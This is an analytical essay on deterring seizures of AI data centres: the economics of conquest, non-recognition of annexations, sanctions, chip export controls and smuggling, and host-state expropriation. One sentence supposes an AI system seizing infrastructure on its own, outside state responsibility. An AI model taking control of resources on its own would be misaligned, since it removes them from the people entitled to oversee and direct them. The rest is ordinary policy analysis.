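Neither argument explains why powerful states don't seize foreign oil fields, since an oil field can be profitable with few local workers. Coe and Markowitz's *Crude Calculations* (2021) attributes this restraint to the potential conqueror's own productivity, which affects the profit from conquest in opposing ways. For instance, higher productivity raises the opportunity cost, because the people and equipment tied up in an occupation could have produced more at home. Gartzke's *Blood and robots* (2019) similarly argues that states with modern economies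 prefer to buy foreign inputs because occupation is no longer worth its cost. A state that can't buy chips because of export controls doesn't have that choice.

### Whether AI changes the answer

Most of these reasons for restraint assume that wealth depends on people who are hard for a conqueror to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a future in which that is no longer true. If AI does most of the work, labour's share of income shrinks and, without redistribution, most income comes from owning capital and land.

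A conqueror today has to persuade or terrorise a workforce, and the people it drives away take their skills with them. A conqueror with capable AI could bring software and robots to do the work instead. It would need nothing from the previous population and would lose little by ending trade with people whose labour it could replace. It would no longer need the ruthlessness Liberman describes to make a conquered economy productive, and Brooks's worry about supervising skilled workers would no longer apply.

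Automated armies could make computing capacity more tempting to seize. Gartzke argues that when machines do the fighting, military power comes from factories rather than from farms and people. A victor that destroys the enemy's robots but leaves the factories standing gains little, so it will want to capture or destroy the factories too. He wrote about factories in general, but a data centre that runs an army's AI would be a similar target. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) named data centres and chip plants as resources that states might fight over.

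This argument depends on a degree of automation that does not yet exist. People still have to replace pumps and repair power lines, and Clancy and Naugle list skilled staff among the things a rival can cut off. Automation would not remove the opportunity cost that Coe and Markowitz describe, since robots guarding a captured site could be doing useful work at home. The argument also applies to land as much as to chips. If land and capital earn most of the income, mines, farmland and sites with cheap power also become more tempting to seize, and the old restraints on territorial conquest would come under more pressure.

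### Why the timing of a penalty matters

An invented example shows how much the short life of chips changes the effect of a penalty. A piece of land yields 10 a year for 50 years, or 500 in total. A cluster yields 40 in its first year and 40% less in each year after that (24, then 14.4, and so on), or 100 in total. A penalty that reduces the yield from some date onwards costs the taker

f × S

where f is the fraction of the yield that the penalty removes and S is the share of the total yield still to come on that date.

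Suppose other states take two years to agree on sanctions, which then halve the yield. Whoever seized the land still has 96% of its total yield to come and loses half of that, or 48% of the total. Whoever seized the cluster has only 36% to come and loses 18%. If the supplier and the operator instead shut down the cluster completely after three months, whoever seized it has received about 10% of the total yield and loses the remaining 90% or so.

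Slow penalties and slow orders to return property therefore suit land, but computing capacity needs faster ones. An owner who recovers the land after two years gets back 96% of its value, while an owner who recovers the cluster gets back 36%, and the taker may have kept copies of whatever the cluster produced.

How weak the slow penalty is depends mainly on how fast the cluster loses value, and that rate is assumed, not measured. If the cluster lost 20% a year instead of 40%, the taker would lose 32% to sanctions that began after two years. The taker's impatience matters less. With the 40% decline, a taker that discounts future gains by 10% a year would lose about 41% on the land and 15% on the cluster.

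The strength of the fast penalty depends on whether somebody can impose it. The land's taker would lose even more from a complete cut-off after three months, 99.5%, but nobody can shut down a field from abroad. If the cluster's taker has spare parts, its own engineers and a secure power supply, the cut-off may never be complete. The loss also depends on what the taker can finish before the cut-off. A taker that trained and copied a model worth 30 in the first three months would lose only 70%, while one that needed four months to get the site running would get nothing.

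The formula also includes only the taker's losses from what it seized. An embargo on the taker's whole economy could cost it far more than the cluster was worth, even if it started two years late, and so could deter the seizure if the taker expected it.

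## Non-recognition: what it withholds from the taker

A government can refuse to recognise a seizure on the day it happens, whereas governments need time to agree on an embargo. Under non-recognition, the taker keeps possession of what it seized, but the government denies that the taker lawfully owns it. How much this harms the taker depends on whether it needs outsiders to accept its ownership.

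### Which seizures trigger the duty

Governments are always free to refuse to recognise another state's gains, but they have a duty to refuse when those gains come from the gravest breaches of international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this duty in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which are not a treaty but which international courts often cite. Article 40 limits the duty to serious breaches of a "peremptory norm", a rule so basic that states cannot agree among themselves to set it aside, such as the ban on aggression or a people's right to self-determination. A breach is serious if it involves a "gross or systematic failure" to comply.

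Under Article 41, other states must then cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, and must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it. In its commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, the Commission acknowledges that the duty to cooperate may go beyond existing law. It regards non-recognition as the minimum response, and says the duty prohibits both formal recognition and acts that imply it.

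The victim state cannot waive the duty of non-recognition, because the breach concerns every state. Geiß (2015), in *Russia's Annexation of Crimea*, concludes that even Ukraine may not accept the 2014 annexation. Ukraine could still agree to transfer the territory later, but only on a new basis clearly separate from Russia's use of force.

The modern practice began with Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. In January 1932, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson told China and Japan that the United States would not recognise any situation or treaty brought about in breach of the 1928 pact against war. The League of Nations adopted this "Stimson doctrine" two months later.

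The International Court of Justice explained what the duty requires in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League mandate and stayed after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. The Court advised other states not to make treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf, and to avoid economic dealings that might entrench its control. South Africa's official acts for Namibia were generally invalid, but the Court made an exception for acts whose rejection would only harm the inhabitants, such as the registration of births, marriages and deaths.

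In July 2024, the Court found Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory unlawful and took a similar approach. It advised states to distinguish between Israel and the territory in their dealings, and to take steps to prevent trade and investment that help maintain the situation. Governments have more to do under this opinion than under the 1971 one, since private companies do most of the trading and investing. Advisory opinions are not binding in themselves, so governments decide how far to follow them.

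### How the old owner's title survives

Suppose an army annexes a district with a data centre in it, and the new authorities transfer the site to their own company. If the old owner later sues in a third country, the judges will normally apply the law of the place where the property was when it changed hands. If the judges' government recognises the annexation, they apply the annexing state's law, under which the transfer was valid. If their government does not recognise it, they apply the host state's law, under which the old owner never lost title. In that case, anyone who buys the chips and brings them within the court's reach risks losing them.

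Northern Cyprus shows how this works for land. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights held that Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, still owned her land in the north, although the constitution of the breakaway state there purported to take it from her. Turkey eventually paid her compensation. In another case, a British couple named Orams built a villa on land whose Greek Cypriot owner had fled in 1974. A Cypriot court ordered them to demolish it and pay damages, and in 2010 the English Court of Appeal allowed the owner to enforce that judgment in England, where they had assets.

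An owner may have better prospects suing a private buyer than suing the state behind the seizure, because the state can claim immunity. In a case about wartime crimes, Italy argued that a foreign state's immunity from being sued conflicted with peremptory norms. According to the United Nations commentary, the International Court of Justice rejected this argument because immunity determines only whether a court may hear a case. The Court added that granting immunity does not amount to recognising an unlawful situation as lawful.

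Banks and insurers face the same risk. A lender that accepts seized machines as security may find that no foreign court will let it collect them. An insurer may doubt whether the taker has any lawful interest to insure. Both can refuse the business or charge more for it. But a state-owned bank in the taker's own country can ignore foreign judgments if it has no assets abroad that a claimant could reach.

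### Five cases

Governments have kept up non-recognition for decades in some cases, with very different results.

| Case | Main aim | Duration | Cost to the taker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria | Uphold the new rule against war | 1932–1945 | Diplomatic isolation, few practical losses | Japan lost it through defeat in the Second World War |
| Baltic states | Reject the Soviet annexation | 1940–1991 | Disputed title, little lost trade | Independence as the Soviet Union collapsed |
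| Namibia | End South Africa's presence | 1966–1990 | Limits on treaties and official dealings | Independence after a long war and negotiations |
| Northern Cyprus | Avoid condoning Turkey's use of force | Since 1974 | Compensation to owners, isolation of the north | Turkey still controls it |
| Crimea | Uphold the rule and return Crimea to Ukraine | Since 2014 | Bans on trade, investment and tourism | Russia still controls it |

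In the three cases that ended, other pressures forced the taker out or made it willing to leave. Non-recognition made more difference to what happened afterwards. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania returned in 1991 as the states that had existed before 1940, and did not have to present themselves as new states breaking away. Geiß cites them, along with Austria, Ethiopia and others, as evidence that collective non-recognition is likely to be effective over time.

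The policy did little to weaken the Soviet Union's day-to-day control of the Baltic states. In *Recognition De Facto, Recognition De Jure, and the United States' Policy*, Tikhonravov finds that Britain and the United States behaved in much the same way, although Britain accepted Soviet control "de facto" (as a fact) but not "de jure" (as lawful), while the United States is often said to have refused both. In 1975, the American consul general in Leningrad said he was in effect the ambassador to the three republics, and the United States placed no special restrictions on importing their goods.

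British creditors bore some of the cost of non-recognition. In 1954, a member of parliament suggested a deal in which the Soviet Union would let them receive Baltic assets held in Britain. The government refused because the deal would have implied de jure recognition.

Refugees had more to gain from non-recognition. About a million people from the Baltic states had fled before the Soviet army returned, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crimea and the Art of Non-Recognition*, and the Soviet Union demanded them back as its citizens. Western governments refused because they did not recognise the annexation. This protection may have been incomplete. Tikhonravov cites research by Robert Vitas indicating that the US Army sent several thousand back against their will, although William Hough maintains that only those who claimed Soviet citizenship had to return.

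Analysts disagree about whether the policy helped bring about Baltic independence. *Why non-recognition matters in Crimea*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls it "instrumental". The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that the policy encouraged the Baltic independence movements, and that Soviet leaders were so sensitive about the issue that they tried to make recognition a condition of a papal visit. But it finds no clear evidence that the policy changed Soviet decisions, and notes that the United States was slow to recognise the restored states in 1991. This more cautious view fits the record better, since the Soviet Union held the territory for as long as it was strong enough to do so.

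After Russia annexed Crimea, the European Union added trade restrictions that the Soviet Union never faced over the Baltic states. It banned imports from the peninsula, investment and tourism services there, and exports of important goods for transport, telecoms and energy. It also froze the assets of entities that had gained from illegal transfers of ownership. ECFR found that traders were evading the bans with false Ukrainian certificates of origin and by abusing a humanitarian exception, and that ships could still dock at ports the rules did not name. Two years after the annexation, Crimea was more closely tied to Russia than before.

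Part of the reason is that Russia absorbed Crimea. Geiß points out that Crimea depends less on recognition than a territory trying to become independent. Its businesses can use Russian banks and ports, whereas a breakaway state needs other governments to accept its passports and documents. A data centre connected to the taker's own economy would also depend less on recognition.

A US draft peace plan from November 2025 would have recognised Crimea as de facto Russian. If Tikhonravov is right about the Baltic states, that label would matter less in practice than whether governments lifted the trade bans.

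### Upholding the rule

O'Mahoney (2018), in *Denying the Spoils of War*, argues that governments persist with non-recognition for so long, even if it rarely reverses a seizure, because they are trying to maintain the rule against aggression. When a state breaks a rule and nobody stops it, other governments cannot tell whether the rule still applies. A joint refusal to recognise the gain makes their disapproval common knowledge, so each government knows that the others disapprove and that they all know this.

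Non-recognition can help deter the next seizure. Many governments will impose costly sanctions only if they expect others to join in, and a shared public position gives them more reason to expect it. Refusing recognition takes little sacrifice, so it cannot prove that a government would accept losses to enforce the rule, but it can distinguish governments that value the rule from those that have given up on it. In the deterrence condition, non-recognition therefore lowers V, the value of control, for the current taker, and may raise R, the chance of a penalty, for the next one.

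O'Mahoney tests the argument by examining what officials said while deciding. By the end of the League's debates on Manchuria, upholding "the principles of peace and right" was the only justification left for refusing recognition. After Turkey invaded Cyprus, British and UN officials worried that recognising the result would condone the use of force. Henry Kissinger, then the American Secretary of State, cared more about good relations with Turkey, but the United States still joined the others in refusing recognition.

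He also surveys 21 cases in which governments debated whether to refuse recognition. In ten of them there was no lasting collective refusal, and in eight of those ten it was unclear whether anyone had broken the rule. In Bangladesh, for example, India's 1971 invasion made independence possible, but India promised to withdraw its troops and the new government had won an election. The other two cases were Kuwait, where military force soon made non-recognition unnecessary, and Ethiopia, where governments abandoned the rule hoping to appease Italy.

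This is better evidence of why governments refuse recognition than of what the refusal achieves. The League reaffirmed the rule over Manchuria in 1933. Italy invaded Ethiopia two years later, and within a few years almost every state had recognised the conquest. Governments dropped their public commitment to the rule once they thought they needed Italy's help against Germany.

Critics dismiss non-recognition as symbolic. Tikhonravov quotes the legal scholar Lauri Mälksoo, who called non-recognition of the Baltic annexation "mainly symbolic", and doubts that anyone serious about opposing Russia's claim to Crimea would copy the American policy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute accepts that non-recognition cannot force a state to leave, but argues that it requires little and preserves a legal basis for restoring the territory if the taker weakens. This is a good argument for land, because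 the land will still be there to restore.

### What a seized data centre would lose

Restoration is a much weaker argument when the seized asset is computing capacity. Japan held Manchuria for 13 years, the shortest of the three cases that ended. At the 40% annual decline in the earlier hypothetical example, a cluster would have about 0.1% of its total yield left after 13 years. The building and its grid connection would keep their value longer, and the owner could still claim compensation for the lost use of the machines.

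Legal title matters most to a taker that wants to run the site as a business. Foreign customers may hesitate to sign contracts for capacity that someone else could claim in court. Lenders need security for their loans, and software companies have reason to refuse licences to an operator they do not recognise as the lawful owner.

In the invented example of a $30 billion site, with an even chance of success and a $4 billion cost of seizure, the expected penalty had to exceed $11 billion to deter the taker. Suppose that 80% of the site's value came from foreign customers, who would pay half as much because the title was disputed. The site would then be worth $18 billion to the taker, and an expected penalty of just over $5 billion would deter the seizure. If only 5% of the value came from foreign customers, the site would still be worth $29.25 billion, and the penalty would have to exceed $10.6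 billion. Non-recognition would therefore barely affect an army or an AI developer that ran its own models on the machines.

Other states would clearly have to refuse recognition if a state annexed the ground under the data centre, but the duty may not apply if its troops occupied the site without claiming the land. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which O'Mahoney cites, bars recognition of any "special advantage resulting from aggression" as well as of territory. Control of the machines could be such an advantage, but governments might disagree about whether a bloodless takeover of one building was a gross breach of the ban on force.

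Most other seizures fall outside Article 40. A host state that nationalises a foreign company's data centre may owe compensation, but protection of foreign property is not generally considered a peremptory norm. Requisitioning infrastructure at home or intruding on it remotely does not normally breach a peremptory norm either. The articles also cover only wrongs by states, so they would not apply to a company or an AI system acting on its own. Governments could still refuse recognition in these cases, but they would have no shared duty to do so and would have to agree on a response.

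A taker could also create doubt by obtaining consent under pressure. When India took over Hyderabad in 1948, the state's ruler withdrew his complaint to the United Nations and said that nobody had coerced him. South Vietnam dropped its request for an urgent Security Council meeting after China seized the Paracel Islands in 1974. O'Mahoney finds that other governments respected these decisions, although both had plausibly been made under duress. The principle that a victim cannot waive the duty of non-recognition may therefore offer little protection in practice. If a data centre's owner signed a transfer agreement at gunpoint, hesitant governments would have a similar excuse.

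### Refusing the outputs

To hurt a taker that uses the machines itself, governments would have to refuse what the machines produce. The UN Council for Namibia tried something similar in 1974. Its decree banned exports of the territory's natural resources without the Council's consent and made unauthorised cargoes liable to seizure, but Namibian uranium continued to reach foreign buyers.

Computing outputs would be harder to trace than uranium or Crimean goods. Inspectors cannot normally tell from a finished model's weights which chips trained it, and a model's answers look the same wherever it runs. Governments would need to list the seized site, make cloud companies disclose where they run customers' work, and require developers to keep training records that inspectors could check. They would also have to decide whether the ban covered a new model trained on the outputs of a banned one.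 The taker would have strong reason to falsify its records, as traders falsified certificates of origin for Crimean goods.

Renting out machine time would be easier to stop, because the customer has to send work to the site and pay someone for it. The chips carry serial numbers, so honest buyers could check them against a register of stolen hardware.

The Namibia exception would complicate even a well-designed ban. If local hospitals kept their records at the site, or the civil registry ran on its servers, other states would have good reason to keep dealing with those services. The taker could then run paid work on the same machines and argue that cutting off the site would harm the inhabitants.

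## Sanctions and export controls: what they cost the taker

A ban on a seized data centre's output does little harm to a taker that uses the machines for its own work. Sanctions can harm the rest of its economy by freezing its assets abroad and restricting its trade, and export controls can keep it from buying the next generation of chips.

### The legal basis

The UN Security Council can order all member states to impose sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter once it finds a threat to or breach of the peace, or an act of aggression. Each of the five permanent members can veto such an order, so the Council offers no protection against a seizure by one of them. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) notes that in the UN's first four decades the Council imposed mandatory sanctions only on Rhodesia and South Africa. It acted more often in the 1990s, but *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr,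 Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts 26 UN cases in 2023, out of about 600 sanctions programmes worldwide.

Most sanctions rest on national law. An American president can declare an emergency and freeze foreign assets by executive order, while the Commerce Department decides who may receive controlled exports. Its rules also cover some goods made abroad, so a chip made in Taiwan with American software or equipment may need an American licence before it can go to a third country. Other governments have their own lists and procedures. Sabatini and Isard (2025) say that the difficulty of coordinating across these jurisdictions significantly hinders enforcement.

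International law lets governments take unfriendly measures that break no obligation to the target. No general rule requires one state to sell chips to another, and trade treaties usually have security exceptions. Freezing a central bank's reserves is harder to justify, because state assets normally have some immunity. A government can still defend the freeze as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes against a wrongdoer to make it comply with the law.

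The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set conditions for countermeasures. The injured state must normally first demand that the wrongdoer stop, and must itself offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Its response must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible. The articles leave open whether states other than the victim may take countermeasures. Many governments froze Russian state assets in 2022 even though Ukraine was the direct victim.

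Countermeasures must end once the wrongdoer has stopped and made reparation, so states can use them to recover a data centre but not to punish the taker indefinitely. A government that returned the site and paid compensation could demand the release of its frozen assets, even if it kept a copy of a model it trained there.

### How a threat becomes a loss

After a seizure, governments must agree on which goods, banks and people to target, and then write rules that companies can follow. Banks, insurers and suppliers do most of the enforcing because they fear prosecution. The French bank BNP Paribas, for example, paid $8.9 billion in penalties for processing payments on behalf of countries under American sanctions.

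The target then adjusts by finding other buyers and suppliers, usually on worse terms, or by making the goods itself. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade sanctions raised Iran's output in some agricultural sectors by up to 30%. The final loss is what remains after these adjustments, and leaders may avoid much of it. Pape argues that even unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents or people without political power. In the deterrence condition, L is the loss that matters to whoever decides on the seizure, which may be much smaller than the country's loss.

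### How often imposed sanctions succeed

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott reviewed 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990. They gave each case two scores from one to four, one for how far the target met the demand and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more. Pape reports that they found 40 successes, or 34%, but Felbermayr and colleagues put the study's success rate at around one-quarter.

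Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Indeterminate | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

That would reduce the success rate to about 4%. Pape attributes the low rate to nationalism, which makes people willing to endure hardship rather than give in to foreigners, and to modern governments' ability to find substitutes. He and Elliott continued the argument in the same journal the following year, in an exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

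The two counts partly measure different things. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions work without force, so he removed cases in which force decided the outcome. A government considering a seizure has to weigh the risks of sanctions and force together, and sanctions that would weaken it before a war are still a reason not to go ahead. But his recoding is a good reason to doubt that sanctions alone would make a government give up something it badly wants.

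The updated edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) uses 174 case studies. Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, describes them as 204 observations and warns against generalising, because the cases differ greatly and the statistical models explain little of the variation.

Even sanctions that force a taker to give up computing capacity could work too late. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force a withdrawal, but that it might take one to two years. The American-led coalition went to war within six months, so nobody knows whether they were right. In one to two years, the taker of the cluster in the earlier invented example would have collected between 40% and 64% of its total yield.

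The Global Sanctions Data Base is now the largest collection of sanctions cases, with 1,547 from 1950 to 2023. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, sanctions meant to prevent a war have succeeded more often than those meant to end one. The database takes its outcomes from public documents and announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues advise treating these with caution when sanctions end after many years, because the original aims may have changed.

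### Threats that work leave no sanctions to count

Counts of imposed sanctions leave out the cases where the threat alone worked, the same selection problem that Fearon described for military threats. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, because a government that would give in to sanctions has good reason to do so before they start.

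Clifton Morgan and other political scientists built a data set that covers threats of sanctions as well as sanctions themselves. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) records 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 never went beyond a threat. Felbermayr and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the data set, targets changed their policies in over half of all cases when threats are included.

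This figure probably overstates how effective sanctions would be in a dispute over a data centre. Almost half of the 1,412 cases are purely trade disputes, and a government can give way on a tariff much more easily than on a strategic asset. Pape excludes trade disputes from his study for a similar reason.

In another respect the figure is too low, because Morgan and colleagues include only explicit threats. The United States has, in effect, a standing threat to sanction any country that tests a nuclear weapon, but counting every country that has never tested one as a success would be absurd. The Global Sanctions Data Base doesn't record threats. A government tempted to seize a foreign-owned data centre would probably face an unspoken threat of this kind, and neither data set can show how often such threats work.

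Large economies have been more likely to sanction much smaller ones since the 1990s, but not before the 1970s. This is an indirect hint that threats of sanctions can work. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that before the 1970s a large country's threat was often enough, so it didn't have to impose sanctions. Small countries had fewer possible trading partners at the time, so they had more to fear from losing one.

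Threats of sanctions work better when they are precise and the expected cost is high. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) finds that their effectiveness rises strongly with the economic cost to the target. A government that makes threats must carry some of them out, even against a target that will not yield, or the next target will assume it is bluffing. Sanctions that fail to reverse one seizure may therefore help prevent another.

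### Russia since 2022

In December 2021, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, President Biden warned Vladimir Putin of severe economic measures, and the G7 governments threatened "massive consequences". American officials also told reporters that they were preparing to restrict Russia's access to chips, but rejected Ukraine's appeals to impose the main sanctions in advance, arguing that sanctions already in force could no longer deter. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Biden said that day that nobody had expected sanctions to prevent the invasion, although Vice-President Kamala Harris had said four days earlier that their purpose was deterrence.

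One explanation is that Russia underestimated the penalty. The harshest measure, a freeze on roughly $300 billion of central bank reserves, came after the invasion, and governments had not publicly threatened it. Europe's dependence on Russian gas and the sanctions that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014 also gave Russia reason to expect something milder. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Crimea sanctions reduced Russia's trade less than the ones imposed in 2022 and 2023.

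The other explanation is that Putin expected heavy sanctions and wanted Ukraine enough to accept them, in which case a clearer threat would have made no difference. Both explanations may be partly true, and we can't tell them apart from the outcome alone. Felbermayr and colleagues report that once the war had begun, hardly any sanctions scholars expected economic pressure to get Russia out, but most still favoured severe measures, which might discourage future aggressors.

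Sanctions had a modest effect on Russia's overall trade. Yalcin and colleagues use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading. They find that Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries fell by about 24% relative to its trade with others. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effect, and British and Japanese ones the smallest. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than the diversion of existing business would explain, which suggests that trading with them had become cheaper. Yalcin and colleagues think this growth could have offset Russia's losses, but they caution that their estimates are relative and wartime trade data are unreliable.

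The chip restrictions were narrower and stricter. The United States extended its export rules to many foreign-made chips bound for Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Russian companies that had designed their own processors. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates then ordered chips and resold them to Russian customers, sometimes through newly created companies. Russia also made it legal to import many foreign brands without the brand owner's consent. Investigators continued to find Western chips in Russian missiles and drones.

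Supplying an AI cluster this way would be harder. A missile needs a few fairly ordinary chips that distributors sell in huge quantities, while a large cluster needs many thousands of recent, compatible chips and the equipment that connects them. But AI chips are so valuable for their weight that a smuggler can make a large profit on a single crate.

### What a cut-off would do to a seized cluster

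Pape distinguishes sanctions, which try to change a government's mind, from a strategic embargo, which withholds critical goods to limit its military power. Denying chips to someone who has seized a cluster can do both. The embargo reduces what the taker gains even if the taker never gives the site back, so the low success rate of sanctions does not reliably measure the embargo's value.

Cutting off spare parts works slowly, and most of a cluster's value comes early, before many machines have failed. The cluster in the invented example would yield 100 in total. If it loses a tenth of its machines each year because the taker can't replace them, the total falls only to 87, and if it loses a quarter each year, to 73.

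Withholding software and technical support adds to the loss, because new models may need newer software versions and security flaws would go unpatched. A taker without its own engineers might lose most of the seized hardware's useful output in the first months.

The threat to future purchases could be much more serious, because it affects every data centre the taker hopes to build. A simple estimate of that loss is

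B × T × (1 − s)

where B is the yearly benefit the taker gets from imported chips, T is the length of the cut-off in years and s is the share of that benefit it can replace through smuggling or domestic production. In the earlier example of a $30 billion site, the expected penalty had to exceed $11 billion to deter a seizure. The following figures are also invented.

| Taker | Yearly benefit from imports | Cut-off | Share replaced | Loss |
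|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with no other source | $5 billion | 3 years | 0% | $15 billion |
| Buyer with smugglers and some domestic chips | $5 billion | 3 years | 40% | $9 billion |
| State already cut off | 0 | 3 years | – | 0 |
| State that controls the supply | $5 billion | 0 | – | 0 |

The threat deters the first buyer if that buyer thinks the chance of a cut-off is above about 73%. Even a certain cut-off wouldn't deter the second buyer, so leakage can make a seemingly severe threat ineffective.

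### Smuggling, substitutes and changing policy

China is the main test of how much restricted hardware gets past export controls. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019 and AI chips in 2022, then tightened the rules in each of the next three years (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Egan reports that smuggling has nevertheless given China access to advanced chips and reduced the American lead.

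The restrictions still cause shortages. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Even so, DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed roughly equally well. Egan regards this as consistent with known trends, since the computation needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a taker that only wanted today's capabilities would need an eighth as much computation in two years, so a modest supply of smuggled chips would be much more useful to it. The trend would not help a taker that wanted to lead the field.

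A country can also get around the controls by making its own chips, though this is slower. China is putting close to $100 billion into chipmaking through a state fund, and Egan thinks its investments could eventually create a supply chain that the United States cannot control. Export controls give China a reason to spend this money, so threatening to impose them may be effective this year but help weaken the same threat in five years.

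American policy has also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on chip exports to most countries, but the Trump administration rescinded them. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* reports that the Trump administration granted Nvidia and AMD licences to sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

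These sales strengthen deterrence by giving the buyer more to lose from a cut-off, but weaken it by letting the buyer build up a stock before a crisis. Foreign governments may also conclude that American restrictions are negotiable and therefore expect any cut-off to be short.

Better tracking of chips would reduce smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories of chips and require location checks in the hardware. It is mainly concerned with terrorists and small hostile states, and a large state with its own chip factories could avoid much of this system.

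### Who could cut off whom

Most host states are in the same position as the first or second buyer in the table. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project whose GPUs they could identify, so a host state that took over an American-run site would risk the chip supply for all its other data centres. Cutting off that supply may be the strongest economic threat anyone could make against a small country with large AI ambitions and no chip industry.

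China has less to lose from new export controls because it already faces restrictions on the best chips and has been building an alternative. The United States has the least to fear. If it seized a foreign company's cluster on its own soil, or ordered American operators abroad to hand over computing time, no other government could stop Nvidia from supplying it.

The United States does not fully control the chip supply. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. Other governments do use economic pressure against the United States, which is the most frequent target in the data of Morgan and colleagues, with 103 cases, although their data include many trade disputes. But Taiwan relies on American military support and the Netherlands relies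 on its alliance with the United States, so both governments would hesitate to cut off the United States over a seized data centre.

Companies and small groups usually need banks and suppliers in countries that enforce sanctions, so they are vulnerable once somebody identifies them. CNAS (2026) reports that many American sanctions in 2025 targeted people outside government, including some involved in cybercrime.

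### Announcing the response in advance

Russia had to guess in 2022 what the sanctions would contain. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States commit credibly in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if a foreign state steals model weights, attacks AI infrastructure or takes other hostile action against American AI companies. The more than 20 experts interviewed and surveyed for the paper put a national deterrence strategy at the top of their list of important priorities.

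The reasoning is that private companies own most of these assets and the government has never said how it would respond to an attack on them, so a foreign state may conclude that the risk is acceptable. If the United States then retaliates, it faces the full risk of escalation without having had the chance to prevent the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders, though they are concerned with states threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

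There is evidence that precise threats work better, which supports making a public commitment. But a government that publishes an exact list of triggers encourages opponents to stay just below them. A host state might demand half of a cluster's machine time instead of taking the building. Ignoring this would make the government's other commitments look weaker, while imposing the full penalty might start a larger dispute than the machine time was worth.

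Gekker and colleagues recognise much of this danger. They propose a detailed, mostly classified internal plan and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. They also note that the United States can usually identify who was behind a major cyber operation but often struggles to prove it publicly, so an automatic penalty could force it to act on evidence that its allies cannot check. Naming data centres as vital could also reveal their value and weaknesses.

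A commitment also has to survive a change of government. *2025 Sanctions Year in Review*, by the compliance company Castellum.AI, lists 584 Russia-related American sanctions in the last 20 days of Biden's presidency and 56 under Trump in the rest of 2025. A taker that expects the next president to lose interest will give the penalty less weight, even if the current president has described it precisely. Congress could make a commitment more durable by writing it into law, but that would also make a mistaken one harder to correct.

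A narrower promise would avoid some of these difficulties. The United States could announce that American suppliers would stop deliveries, repairs and software support to any foreign site that a state had taken by force, and decide on any wider sanctions at the time. Confirming that soldiers had occupied a building would not require secret intelligence, and suppliers could act within days. But a parts embargo alone cut the yield by only 13% in the example above, so a taker with capable engineers would be deterred only if it also feared for its future chip purchases.

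## When a host state takes over a foreign-owned data centre

A host state can take over a foreign-owned data centre without an army, because its police can enter the building and its officials already decide on the permits and the grid connection. Unlike an invader, it can also do so legally, since international law lets a state take foreign property on its own territory if it follows certain rules and pays compensation.

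### When a taking is lawful

Customary international law and most investment treaties set four conditions for a lawful expropriation. The state must act for a public purpose, not discriminate against the owner, follow due process and pay compensation, usually the asset's market value just before the taking. A government could easily name a public purpose for taking AI chips, such as national security, so the compensation condition tends to matter most.

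In a direct expropriation, the state transfers title to itself or physically seizes the property. In an indirect one, the owner keeps title but suffers a "substantial deprivation" of value or control. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, the tribunal's examples in *Sempra v Argentina* (2007) included a state managing a company's daily operations. Refusing a permit can also count as indirect expropriation. In *Metalclad v Mexico* (2000), a town refused to let an American company open a landfill that federal officials had approved, and the tribunal ordered Mexico to pay about $16.7 million.

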